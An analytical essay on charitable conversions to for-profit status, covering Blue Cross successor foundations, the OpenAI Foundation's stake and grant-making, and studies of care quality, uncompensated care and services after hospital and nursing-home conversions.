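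The effect of tighter rules on hospital sale prices is less clear. Consumer Reports' *White Knights* (2013) compared California hospital sales, including their prices, before and after the state's hospital conversion law. The report found faults in the law but concluded that it was too early to tell whether fixing them would have changed the outcomes.

### The foundations that received the money

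By February 2000 conversions had produced more than 134 successor foundations with over $15 billion in assets, according to figures that Yates and David cite. The foundations averaged roughly $110 million each, though the three largest, all in California, held far more. Money for health grants in the United States had roughly doubled in a short time. Researchers quoted in Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* called the shift "the largest redeployment of charitable assets in U.S. history".

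Most of these foundations fund work that promotes health or helps people get care. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. The two that came from Blue Cross of California planned at least $150 million of grants in 1996. The Wellness Foundation gave Consumers Union two grants to scrutinise other conversions.

A successor foundation can do little for the public if the old company still runs it. In September 1994 Blue Cross of California proposed a foundation whose board would consist of its own directors. The foundation's proposed tax category would have let it contribute to election campaigns and sponsor ballot measures. It could also have paid for research that helped the for-profit business. Under the final terms, new and independent members held a majority on the board of the larger of two foundations, and three search firms helped find them.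 Former Blue Cross directors kept a majority on the smaller one's board, but its charter barred it from politics and imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules. Changing those protections required the attorney general's consent.

Yates and David also worried about state interference. A bill in the mid-1990s would have put the assets of all California's successor foundations into one large public foundation. It passed the Assembly but died in the Senate. They argued that the public should have its say before a conversion, and that afterwards the trustees should be as free as those of any other foundation. They were defending their own independence, but a foundation that lawmakers can reorganise at will would struggle to plan grants over many years.

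The Blue Cross foundations received money without control, largely because of the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association. The association owns the Blue Cross name and can withdraw a company's licence to use it. During the California negotiations it announced rules that protected a plan's managers from being replaced. It also tried to keep the old directors in charge of the foundation and of any sale of stock. The state's corporations commissioner objected but could not get the rules changed much, because the company would have lost much of its value without the name.

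The association also limited the voting stake any one shareholder could hold in a licensed company. A foundation that received most of a company's stock therefore had to sell it down over time. Until then, it had to place much of the stock under arrangements that restricted how it could vote. This prevented the foundation from using its shares to direct the insurer's prices or coverage.

Forced selling had the one advantage of spreading the foundation's risk. The Wellness Foundation's assets grew from about $350 million to more than $1 billion after a series of corporate mergers, but its grants could have fallen just as sharply if the same company had done badly. A foundation with a broad purpose, such as better health in California, loses little by selling such shares except the chance of further gains. For a charity whose purpose is to influence one company, the votes that come with the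 shares matter more than diversification.

### OpenAI's 26 percent

By that standard the OpenAI Foundation received an unusual deal, since it has both a large shareholding and control of the company. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, with Orson Aguilar, 2026) points out that control comes from a separate class of stock. The Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still choose the company's directors, a protection the Blue Cross foundations did not have.

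The shareholding was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, adds in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. This right is called a warrant, and OpenAI has said that the milestone is a share price more than ten times higher after 15 years. According to a tax filing quoted by Slashdot, the Foundation's equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion.

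These sums are much larger than those discussed a few months earlier. According to *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, people expected an offer of about $40 billion for the nonprofit's interest early in 2025. Investors had by then valued the company at $157 billion, on condition that it left the nonprofit's control. Most observers thought $40 billion was too low. Elon Musk then bid $97.4 billion. As at HealthNet, a rival's bid made a low price harder to defend, although the essay repeats a rumour that Musk bid because he expected the board to refuse.

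The Foundation's share of the company, however, barely changed. Forty billion dollars was about 25 percent of the $157 billion valuation, and the Foundation ended up with 26 percent. Most of the increase in dollars came from the company's growth. The real improvement was that the final deal left the charity with control as well as the shares, whereas the $40 billion would have paid for its control too.

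Critics compare the 26 percent with the nonprofit's old claim to everything above the cap on investors' returns. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that this claim entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of the company's cash flows if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI's leaders had encouraged that view. Greg Brockman, the company's president, once said that if OpenAI succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world.

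According to the court order in Musk's case, investors were due the first $250 billion, which allows a rough check of this. If the company were certain to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's residual claim would be worth at most about $250 billion, nearly twice what it received. But the company's future is far from certain, and uncertainty makes a residual claim more valuable, because the nonprofit cannot get less than zero in a bad outcome and collects almost everything in a very good one.

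Defenders of the deal can argue that $500 billion was the price of a company without profit caps, and that investors might have paid much less for the capped company or refused to invest at all. The Foundation's old claim would also have produced nothing for years, whereas Taylor says the new shares give it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI and did not block the deal. The Foundation also kept control, so the 26 percent stake had to pay for only part of what it had held.

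Some critics accept that new investors wanted uncapped shares but ask why OpenAI lifted the caps on returns from money that earlier investors had already put in. I think this is the hardest point for OpenAI to answer. The terms of the April 2025 funding round gave some investors bargaining power, which explains why OpenAI gave something away but does not show that the charity received enough in exchange.

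### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that investors' returns are capped at $100 billion in total and the charity owns any value above that. The company has a 90 percent chance of being worth $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of being worth $4 trillion. These figures are invented, and the example ignores the delay before anyone is paid.

| Outcome | Chance | Company | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share at a flat 26% |
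|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 90% | $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| Enormous success | 10% | $4,000 billion | $3,900 billion | $1,040 billion |
| Expected value | | $490 billion | $390 billion | about $127 billion |

Under the cap, the charity's share is about 80 percent of the company's expected value, even though it gets nothing nine times out of ten. Exchanging that for a flat 26 percent costs the charity about $263 billion on average. A warrant might recover some of this, but to make up the whole difference in the example, the charity would have to own about 92 percent of the company after an enormous success.

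The result does not depend much on the 10 percent figure. The capped claim is worth more than the flat stake as long as the chance of enormous success is above about 0.9 percent.

Rising caps matter more, because they let investors collect more before the charity does. If the cap grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach about $619 billion after ten years, and the charity's expected share would fall from $390 billion to $338 billion. The flat stake would be worth more than that share only when the cap reached about $2.7 trillion, after roughly 18 years. New fundraising could make this happen sooner, since each group of investors would have its own capped claim.

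The need for new capital is the strongest argument for the exchange. Suppose the company can reach $4,000 billion only with money that investors will not provide under a cap. If keeping the cap cuts the chance of enormous success from 10 percent to 3 percent, the charity's expected share falls to $117 billion, and the flat 26 percent becomes the better deal. The break-even point is about 3.3 percent, so the exchange benefits the charity only if the cap would have reduced the company's chance of enormous success by about two thirds or more.

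A charity might also care about more than the average payout. In the ordinary case, the flat stake gives it $26 billion and the capped claim gives it nothing. If it wants to fund safety research before very powerful AI arrives, a smaller, reliable sum may do more good than a much larger one that comes too late.

OpenAI's hopes for AGI make the price harder to defend, because the more seriously one takes them, the more the nonprofit's old residual claim was worth. Its best reply is that it would have achieved little of what it hoped for without new investors, but no public figures show how much the caps on investors' returns reduced its chances of success.

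### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The OpenAI nonprofit's grants were small relative to its claims on the company. Its 2024 tax return lists $7.6 million of grants under one programme, and it had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. That year it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, most of it through the People-First AI Fund, which supports community groups. The fund's first round gave $40.5 million to 208 groups, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, later added $9.5 million, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

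Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The OpenAI Foundation's defence is that its wealth is mostly shares in a company that is not yet publicly traded. That is a fair explanation for 2025, when the restructuring had only just closed, but it becomes weaker with time. At the value in the tax filing, selling 1 percent of its equity would raise about $1.4 billion.

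When the restructuring closed, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no announced deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against risks from AI. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The first health work would include Alzheimer's research, and the resilience programme would cover biological threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on children.

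Large grants followed in the autumn. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for shareable scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would split another $50 million. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It had therefore met its target for the year early if approved grants count, but it had not yet paid all of the money.

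One billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of the Foundation's $167 billion. A private foundation of that size would normally have to pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so that rule does not apply to it, and it could hardly have spent $8 billion well when it hired most of its grant-making staff in 2026. But no comparable rule will require it to spend more later.

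Some of the foundation's staff came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded the company, and Anna Makanju, who leads the work with civil society, was one of its vice presidents. Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Former employees may understand AI's risks better than most outsiders, but may also find it harder to fund work that criticises OpenAI.

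The Foundation's wealth creates a similar difficulty because almost all of it is in OpenAI, whose safety decisions the Foundation is supposed to oversee. If delaying a new model lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, equal to more than half of its $25 billion commitment. The Foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by selling shares gradually, as the Blue Cross foundations had to do, and it would still have the power to appoint directors.

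## Quality of care after hospitals and nursing homes converted

A fair price compensates the public for a charity's business, but it doesn't help the patients who keep using that business under its new owner. Economists and doctors have compared death rates, complications and staffing before and after hundreds of conversions, and their results conflict. Research on hospital conversions in the 1980s and 1990s suggests some harm, as does most research on nursing homes. A much larger study of hospitals that converted in the 2000s detected no harm.

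### Why theory predicts harm

Contract-failure theory, Hansmann's explanation of why nonprofits exist, also predicts that once the ban on distributing profits ends, quality will fall where customers cannot judge it. Medicine should be especially vulnerable because, as Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963, patients know far less about medicine than the people treating them.

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made the argument more exact in 1997 with a theory of incomplete contracts. A contract can cover only what the parties can describe in advance and a court can check later. Their main example is a government that hires a private prison company. It can specify the number of cells, but it can hardly specify how guards should treat prisoners in every situation. Economists call what the contract leaves out noncontractible quality. Private owners have stronger reasons to cut costs but also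 to find real improvements, so the theory predicts trouble only where cost cuts do serious damage that no contract can rule out.

Suppose a cut saves s dollars and does h dollars' worth of harm to patients. The manager keeps a share k of the saving, and patients or regulators notice and punish a share d of the harm. The manager profits from the cut whenever k × s is greater than d × h.

In a hypothetical example, a cut saves $100,000 and does $300,000 of harm, of which outsiders notice a tenth. An owner who keeps the whole saving gains $100,000 and loses $30,000 from the harm outsiders notice, so the owner makes the cut. A nonprofit manager who benefits from only a tenth of the saving gains $10,000 and loses the same $30,000, so the manager doesn't. If outsiders noticed half of the harm, the owner would lose $150,000 and wouldn't make the cut either. The theory therefore predicts that conversion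 will damage hidden quality but not visible quality.

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, applied this to hospitals. Medicare pays a fixed price for each stay, so better care does not earn a higher payment. A profit-seeking hospital therefore has reason to spend on things patients can see, such as rooms, food and some impressive equipment, and to save on diagnostic tests, treatments that Medicare does not pay for separately, and discharge planning, such as making sure that heart attack patients go home with the right drugs. People readily blame a hospital for a death on the ward but seldom for one eight months later, so harm should show up more in late deaths than in early ones.

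In theory, patients who cannot complain should fare worst under for-profit ownership. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a Swedish study, reviews earlier research in which for-profit homes tended to give worse care to residents who had dementia or no living relatives. This fits the theory well, but the research compares homes under different owners rather than following homes that changed hands.

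### How researchers isolate the effect of a conversion

The easiest comparison is between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals at a single point in time. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71 percent of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54 percent at nonprofits. But the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, the for-profit hospitals were less likely to be large or to be major teaching institutions.

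*Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) describes work by the economists Mark McClellan and Douglas Staiger on elderly heart patients. For-profit hospitals had higher death rates, but about half of the gap disappeared when McClellan and Staiger compared hospitals within the same county. For-profit hospitals tended to be in places where hospital care was worse in general.

Comparing the same hospital before and after a conversion holds its location constant, but other things change over time. KFF Health News' *Concerns Grow Over Quality of Care* describes Scandia Village, a nursing home in rural Wisconsin where residents began to wait a long time for help after a new owner took over in 2019. The new owner was itself a nonprofit, and the pandemic began soon after the takeover, so this case alone can't show what effect the change of owner had.

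Researchers therefore add a control group of similar institutions that did not convert. They subtract the change in the control group from the change at the converting institutions over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. In Sloan's data, the share of elderly patients who died in hospital fell from 8.2 to 7.6 percent at hospitals that became for-profit, which looks like an improvement. But it fell further at the comparison hospitals, from 8.7 to 7.5 percent, so the converting hospitals did 0.6 percentage points worse than the general trend. After Sloan adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, this apparent harm disappeared too.

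The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without any conversions. That is doubtful, because institutions do not convert at random. Most converting hospitals were in financial trouble. If their care was already getting worse, a careless researcher would blame the conversion for a decline that began earlier. Sloan also points out that some would otherwise have closed, so a hospital could deteriorate after converting and still serve its town better than no hospital.

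With nursing homes, too, differences that predate a change of ownership can be mistaken for its effects. According to the University of Michigan's *Corporate churning associated with lower nursing home quality*, a team led by David Grabowski of Harvard found that chains bought and sold homes that already had quality problems, and that the problems continued under the new owner. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports that homes that went from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved both before and after the switch, so the switch cannot explain all of the improvement.

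Adjusting for how ill patients are has its own weakness, because researchers rely on diagnoses recorded by hospitals, which can be paid more when they record patients as sicker. Research that Sloan reviews found a sharp increase in converting hospitals' use of the most expensive category for pneumonia and similar infections. If a hospital starts recording the same patients as sicker, its adjusted death rate will look better than it should.

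### Hospital conversions in the 1980s and 1990s

Picone and colleagues tried to deal with several of these problems. They linked a national survey of older Americans to Medicare records and death dates, which gave them 73,503 admissions to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. Of those hospitals, 133 became for-profit and 81 stopped being for-profit. The survey recorded whether people could bathe, walk and manage money before they fell ill, so the economists knew more about the patients than hospital records alone would show.

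At hospitals that converted, the unadjusted share of patients who died within a year of admission was 24.8 percent for those admitted five or more years before conversion, 38.7 percent for those admitted one to two years after it, and 33.2 percent for those admitted later.

After adjustment, the chance of dying within a year was about 9 percentage points higher one to two years after conversion. It had not risen before conversion, which counts against the idea that care was already deteriorating. Three or more years after conversion, the difference was close to zero. Deaths within 30 days and within six months also rose at first, but by amounts that chance could explain, so the clearest harm was in late deaths, as the theory predicts.

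Employment followed a similar course, reaching its lowest point one to two years after conversion and then recovering slightly. In the year of conversion, the wage bill fell much faster than the number of employees, which suggests that hospitals lost their more skilled and expensive staff. Operating margins ended up about 6 percentage points higher than they had been five or more years before conversion.

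Picone and colleagues offer two explanations. New managers may have cut too far to raise profits, seen the results and hired people back. Or the upheaval of any takeover may have harmed patients until staff adjusted. Hospitals that left for-profit ownership also went through upheaval, but their death rates did not rise and their total employment grew. Case studies of conversions in both directions also found no major disruption. This evidence favors the first explanation but does not prove it.

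The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The paper's averages imply that only about 200 of the admissions fell one to two years after a conversion to for-profit ownership, so the 9-point increase amounts to roughly 18 extra deaths. Given the standard error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The later recovery is also uncertain, because the estimate is near zero but compatible with a lasting rise of 7 points. When the economists compared hospitals with others in the same area instead of with their own past, they found increases of about 12 points at first and 5 points later. The sample also mixes former nonprofits with former public hospitals.

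Sloan's own study used a far larger sample of about 419,000 hospital stays by people over 65 at 1,215 hospitals from 1988 to 1996. The patients had suffered strokes, hip fractures, heart disease, heart failure or pneumonia. Forty-nine of the hospitals became for-profit, and 6,050 of the stays followed their conversion.

He found no effect on deaths in hospital. But among patients admitted for other conditions, the share who developed pneumonia as a complication rose from 3.8 to 5.0 percent at converting hospitals, while it stayed at 4.2 percent in the comparison group. In his most complete model, the increase was about half a percentage point, with borderline statistical significance. Complications did not rise at hospitals that left for-profit ownership.

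These two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sloan's records ended when patients left the hospital, so he could not count the later deaths that Picone and colleagues measured. After conversion, hospitals also transferred more patients to other hospitals, an increase of about 4 percentage points over a usual rate of 10 percent. Deaths after these transfers would not count among the first hospital's deaths. Average stays also fell from 8.5 days to 7.0, somewhat more than at the comparison hospitals. In-hospital mortality could therefore easily have stayed level even if patients were doing worse overall.

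*Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* (Shen, 2003) also found that, among hospitals that changed ownership between 1987 and 1998, those that became for-profit cut staff more than the others.

### Hospital conversions in the 2000s

A 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha in the medical journal JAMA challenged the earlier findings. It compared 237 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit with 631 that did not. The two groups were matched on size, teaching status and local market, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Healthcare Dive reports that the data covered 1.8 million Medicare patients at the converting hospitals and 4.8 million at the others.

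A study covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds* compared the two years before conversion with the two years after, leaving out the year of the change. Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the control hospitals. Death rates at the converting hospitals did not change. Both groups improved by similar amounts on process measures, which record how often hospitals give the treatment that guidelines recommend.

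In the Times Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016), Joynt said that death rates had not risen, "even for vulnerable populations like the disabled", and that quality had not suffered "in the ways that we could measure quality".

The study did not settle where the extra money came from. The converting hospitals did not treat more Medicare patients or collect noticeably more from Medicare. The researchers suggested that the new owners had cut costs or obtained better payments from private insurers. If most of the gain came from insurers, the hospitals had little need to cut care, and the result would be weaker evidence of what happens when an owner raises profits by cutting costs.

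For a nonprofit hospital converting today, this study is better evidence than the older work because it is more recent, it covers many more patients, and every converting hospital in it started as a nonprofit. But it covers only Medicare patients and only the first two years after conversion.

### Nursing homes

Nursing home residents may stay for years, many have dementia, and their relatives see only part of their care. If contract-failure theory holds for any kind of health care, it should hold for nursing homes.

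*Does Nonprofit Ownership Matter for Firm Performance?* (Lu and Lu, 2022) followed American nursing homes from 2006 to 2017. Homes in financial distress were more likely to convert from nonprofit to for-profit. Converted homes raised their margins by lowering costs, while their revenue from residents stayed the same. Their quality of care declined on average.

The decline in quality depended on what the new owners cut. Some reduced the number of registered nurses, the most highly trained nursing staff, and others reduced overhead staff. Both cuts saved money, but only the loss of registered nurses harmed quality. Homes in severe financial distress cut those nurses aggressively and deteriorated badly, while homes in better financial health kept them and largely avoided a decline. Lu and Lu therefore recommend that regulators focus on conversions of distressed homes.

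*Does Ownership Conversion From Nonprofit To For-Profit Benefit the Public?* (2019), a working paper on the same kind of conversion with data up to 2015, reported a more favourable result. It found that quality fell only immediately after conversion, and not at all in homes that for-profit chains bought. Total nurse staffing stayed level, although its mix changed. The two analyses cover nearly the same years, so their different results suggest that such findings depend heavily on the choice of data and method.

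The working paper also addressed Sloan's question about closure, using statistical models to predict what would have happened to the homes that closed if they had become for-profit instead. About 22 percent could have become more profitable and reached positive margins, and about 38 percent could have maintained or improved their quality. Conversion might therefore have rescued some of these homes, but most would probably have kept losing money or provided worse care.

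Grabowski is more sceptical that investors can rescue nursing homes. He told KFF Health News that he could not tell how they would save money "without cutting back on the level of quality". The outlet also reports that some for-profit operators pay high rents and management fees to companies they own. These payments can make a home look poor on paper while its owners profit, and they leave less money for nurses.

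### Privatised public hospitals and private-equity purchases

Two newer groups of studies find increases in deaths, but neither examines quite the same event as a nonprofit conversion.

Privatisation moves a hospital out of government control, and the new operator may be a nonprofit. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied 258 American public hospitals that were privatised between 2000 and 2018. Before privatisation, their losses averaged about 4 percent of revenue. Private operators made them profitable by employing fewer people and earning more per patient. Death rates rose among patients aged 65 and over, and the economists estimate that the privatisations led to about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period.

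That is between three and four deaths per hospital per year, too few for a board or a local newspaper to notice without national data. The first version of the paper, in January 2023, left quality of care to later research, and the result on deaths first appeared in a revision. The cause is unclear, because SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reported that privatisation had not affected nursing staff. Some of the damage may have come from reduced access to care rather than worse treatment of admitted patients.

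Evidence from other countries is mostly similar. A review of 13 before-and-after studies from several high-income countries, led by Benjamin Goodair of Oxford, concluded that privatised hospitals typically delivered worse care (Medical Xpress, 2024). However, the review defined quality broadly. Its measures included doctors' workload and patients' type of insurance as well as health outcomes (Belli, *Study: Hospital privatization reduces care quality*, 2024). By contrast, *Changes in hospital efficiency after privatization* found that German hospitals that became for-profit grew more efficient, and that adjusting for deaths in hospital did not reduce the gain. One proposed explanation is that Germany had begun to require public quality reports.

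Private-equity firms buy companies with investors' money, often with heavy borrowing, and usually plan to sell them within several years. Many of the companies they buy were never nonprofits. A September 2025 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine used Medicare records from 2009 to 2019 to compare 49 hospitals that these firms had bought with 293 similar hospitals. After the purchases, there were seven extra deaths per 10,000 emergency department visits, on top of a baseline of 52, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality*. The researchers thought staffing cuts were a likely cause.

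A study of Florida nursing homes between 2000 and 2007 suggests that this kind of damage can build up over time. The longer private-equity firms owned a home, the fewer registered nurses it employed and the more violations inspectors found, the Center for Medicare Advocacy reports. If for-profit hospitals follow the same course, two years of observation will not be enough to show the full harm. But Picone and colleagues found that the harm was greatest soon after conversion.

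### Why the results differ

The table sets out what changed hands in the main American studies and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Change of owner | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picone and colleagues | Nonprofit or public hospital to for-profit | 1984–1995 | More deaths within a year of admission at first, then no clear effect |
| Sloan | Nonprofit or public hospital to for-profit | 1988–1996 | No change in deaths in hospital, more pneumonia complications |
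| Joynt, Orav and Jha | Nonprofit hospital to for-profit | 2002–2010 | No change in deaths or process measures |
| Lu and Lu | Nonprofit nursing home to for-profit | 2006–2017 | Lower quality, mainly in distressed homes |
| Duggan and colleagues | Public hospital to private operator | 2000–2018 | More deaths among older patients |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | Hospital to private-equity firm | 2009–2019 | More deaths in emergency departments |

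The sharpest disagreement is between Picone and colleagues and the JAMA study, and the time window cannot explain it. Both examined the first two years after conversion, when Picone and colleagues found the most harm. The JAMA study left out the year of conversion, but that should not have hidden much, since Picone and colleagues found no increase in deaths during that year.

The studies' different periods are a more promising explanation. During the 2000s the federal government began publishing hospitals' scores on its Hospital Compare website, and groups such as Leapfrog pressed hospitals on safety. Picone and colleagues had wanted to know how often heart patients left hospital with aspirin and beta blockers. By the time of the JAMA study, hospitals had to worry that anyone could look up such figures. In the inequality above, publication raises d, the share of harm that outsiders notice,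 so an owner who keeps every dollar saved has less reason to make the cut. Contract-failure theory is therefore consistent with both results. But Duggan and colleagues found more deaths in roughly the same years, so publication cannot have protected patients everywhere.

Chance may account for part of the gap, because an estimate from about 200 admissions could be much too high. The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. A 2026 study of heart attack patients, *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, found a slightly lower death rate during the first stay at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits (6.26 percent versus 6.53 percent), but more unplanned readmissions in the month after discharge.

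Financial distress explains much of the variation among nursing homes but less of the hospital results. The hospitals in the JAMA study also had weak margins before they converted, yet their measured quality did not decline, possibly because hospitals can get more money from private insurers, whereas the converted nursing homes cut costs.

The buyer may matter more than the legal form. Sloan describes case studies of sixteen hospitals in which joining a larger system changed decisions more than the particular switch in ownership did. In one of the markets that McClellan and Staiger examined, a for-profit company bought a hospital with high death rates, and the hospital's results improved. An experienced chain that intends to stay has more reason to protect its reputation than an investor who plans to sell in five years, because some of the damage from poor care will emerge after the investor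 has sold.

### Is ownership a distraction?

Jha concluded from the JAMA study that focusing on for-profit or nonprofit status "is a distraction" if the aim is to improve hospital care (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

The case for this rests on more than a single null result. McClellan and Staiger found only a small average gap between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, and very wide variation within each group. A patient who knows a hospital's death rate therefore learns little more from its legal form. On this view, a bad hospital deserves no extra protection for being a nonprofit. Regulators can act on quality directly by publishing results, inspecting wards and paying more for better care. Blocking a conversion is a crude substitute, and it may leave a struggling hospital without the money or management it needs.

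A study that finds no change in published quality scores after a conversion is weak evidence against contract-failure theory, because measured quality is what a profit-seeking owner is least likely to cut. The theory predicts savings on care that the government doesn't measure and publish, such as the time a nurse spends with a frightened patient.

Owners can also improve a score without improving care. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* found that home health agencies' self-reported scores rose after a change of owner, but their patients' hospitalization rate did not change. Most of these sales did not involve a nonprofit. Penn LDI's *Nursing Home Closures Held Steady Despite the Pandemic But Rural Access Worsened* reports that after recent nursing home sales, scores on clinical measures rose while inspection results and nurse staffing declined. The researchers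 said the higher scores might reflect greater efficiency or a change in how the new owners reported them.

This reply can't be disproved if it always places the harm in whatever nobody has measured. It is persuasive about process scores but much less so about mortality, because deaths are difficult to hide and the JAMA study found no increase in them. The study could still have missed extra deaths if they came too late or were too few to detect, and Picone and colleagues, and later Duggan and colleagues, found harm of roughly that kind.

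Jha's argument works best where outsiders can measure most of what matters and the institution cannot influence the figures. Hospital care in the 2000s came closer to meeting those conditions than nursing home care does. Where good outcome measures are lacking, staffing is the most useful early sign of harm, because payroll records show the loss of registered nurses long before anyone can count later deaths. A smaller payroll does not prove harm by itself, since the nursing homes that cut only overhead maintained their quality.

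## Mission adherence: prices, access and unprofitable services after conversion

Mission adherence is how far an organisation's conduct still serves its founding purpose. Quality is narrower, covering only how well the organisation treats the people it serves. Suppose a hospital founded for a city's poor buys better equipment for heart surgery and closes its psychiatric emergency room, which lost money. Its surgical patients may do better, while people in a mental health crisis have to go elsewhere. Research on deaths and staffing would miss that loss because it covers only admitted patients.

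### What researchers count

Researchers usually measure how well a hospital keeps to its mission by its uncompensated care, which neither the patient nor an insurer pays for. This consists of charity care, for which the hospital never expected payment, and bad debt, the bills that patients leave unpaid. Researchers also check whether the hospital keeps services that lose money, and how many of its patients are uninsured or have Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which pays hospitals relatively little. For insurers, they look at premiums and at who can get coverage, especially people whose illnesses are expensive to treat.

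Charity care and bad debt can move in opposite directions. California Healthline's *For-Profit Hospitals* describes a Consumers Union report that charity care fell after conversions while bad debt soared. The group took this as a sign that for-profit hospitals were billing patients for care that used to be free. A spokesperson for Tenet Healthcare, a for-profit chain, replied that hospitals now rarely treat anyone without sending a bill. For-profits also have a tax reason to record unpaid debts, so hospital officials preferred to count charity care and bad debt together.

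The combined figure is the fairer measure of what a hospital gives up, but it doesn't show what happens to patients. A patient who cannot pay a $5,000 bill adds as much to the total as one given the same care for free, but may get calls from debt collectors for years.

### Free care at converted hospitals

The largest study of uncompensated care, by Kenneth Thorpe and colleagues, tracked 431 hospital conversions between 1991 and 1998. According to KFF Health News' *Uncompensated Care Declines when Not-for-Profit Hospitals Convert to For-Profit*, uncompensated care fell from 5.3 to 4.7 percent of expenses at nonprofits that became for-profit, or about $400,000 per hospital. At public hospitals that became for-profit, it fell from 5.2 to 2.5 percent (2.7 according to Sloan), or about $800,000 a year. The share therefore fell by about a ninth at the nonprofits and about half at the public hospitals.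 Most of the public hospitals were small and rural, so their uninsured patients may have had nowhere else nearby to go.

Smaller studies mostly found no decline. Researchers who studied seventeen purchases of nonprofit hospitals in California between 1980 and 1992 concluded that such deals do not lead "uniformly to less uncompensated care", California Healthline's *For-Profit Conversions* reported. Two of those researchers later compared 80 conversions in California, Florida and Texas with 129 similar hospitals and found essentially no difference in uncompensated care, prices or unprofitable services, according to *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (Hadley, Gray and Collins, 2001).

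These results do not rule out Thorpe's, because a drop of 0.6 percentage points is easy to miss among seventeen hospitals, whose free care also varies from year to year with local unemployment. But the results make a large drop at the typical converted nonprofit unlikely.

Holding other factors constant, Sloan found that among admitted patients aged 1 to 64, the share with Medicaid rose by about 7 percentage points after a hospital became for-profit, and the share without insurance rose by about 3 points. For-profit companies had tended to buy hospitals with relatively few such patients, but they did not then turn more of them away.

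Free care could have fallen while admissions held steady if the new owners collected more from the uninsured patients they admitted, or if they cut free outpatient care, which Sloan's data did not cover. One sign of a shift towards profitable work in his data is that the share of vaginal births fell by about 2.5 percentage points after hospitals became for-profit. He presumed that caesarean sections were more profitable on average.

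Hadley and colleagues compared 105 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit with 278 that seemed likely to convert but did not, which gives a rough test of Sloan's point that some converting hospitals would otherwise have closed. By 1996, 16.2 percent of the converted hospitals had closed, compared with 13.2 percent of the others, and the researchers found no detectable effect of conversion on survival. Hospitals that sought a buyer may have been in worse trouble than the statistics could show, so conversion could still have saved some of them. Births and emergency visits changed similarly in both groups, but outpatient visits grew more slowly at the converted hospitals over the first three years.

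### Services that lose money

A hospital can also abandon part of its mission by not offering a service. Jill Horwitz's *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005) compared the services that American urban hospitals offered from 1988 to 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services such as open-heart surgery. Government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones such as psychiatric emergency care, and nonprofits often fell in between.

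Most of this evidence compares different hospitals, so it cannot show that a given hospital would drop its psychiatric service after converting. Horwitz's evidence on home health care comes closer because it follows a change in incentives over time. For-profit hospitals moved into home care fastest when Medicare paid well for it and left fastest after Congress cut payments in 1997. A converted hospital that behaved the same way might keep an unprofitable service for years and then close it when its finances changed, after most researchers had stopped tracking the hospital.

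### Blue Cross plans and their premiums

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers had a more specific mission than most hospitals. States gave them tax breaks and in exchange expected them to act as insurers of last resort, covering people other companies refused.

An early study, *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions* (Hall and Conover, 2003), found little sign that converted plans had raised premiums faster than medical costs or had become much stricter about whom they would insure. The most visible change was harder bargaining with doctors and hospitals over prices. Hall and Conover concluded that conversions had not yet seriously harmed affordability or access at the state level, but warned that the effects in any one state were difficult to predict.

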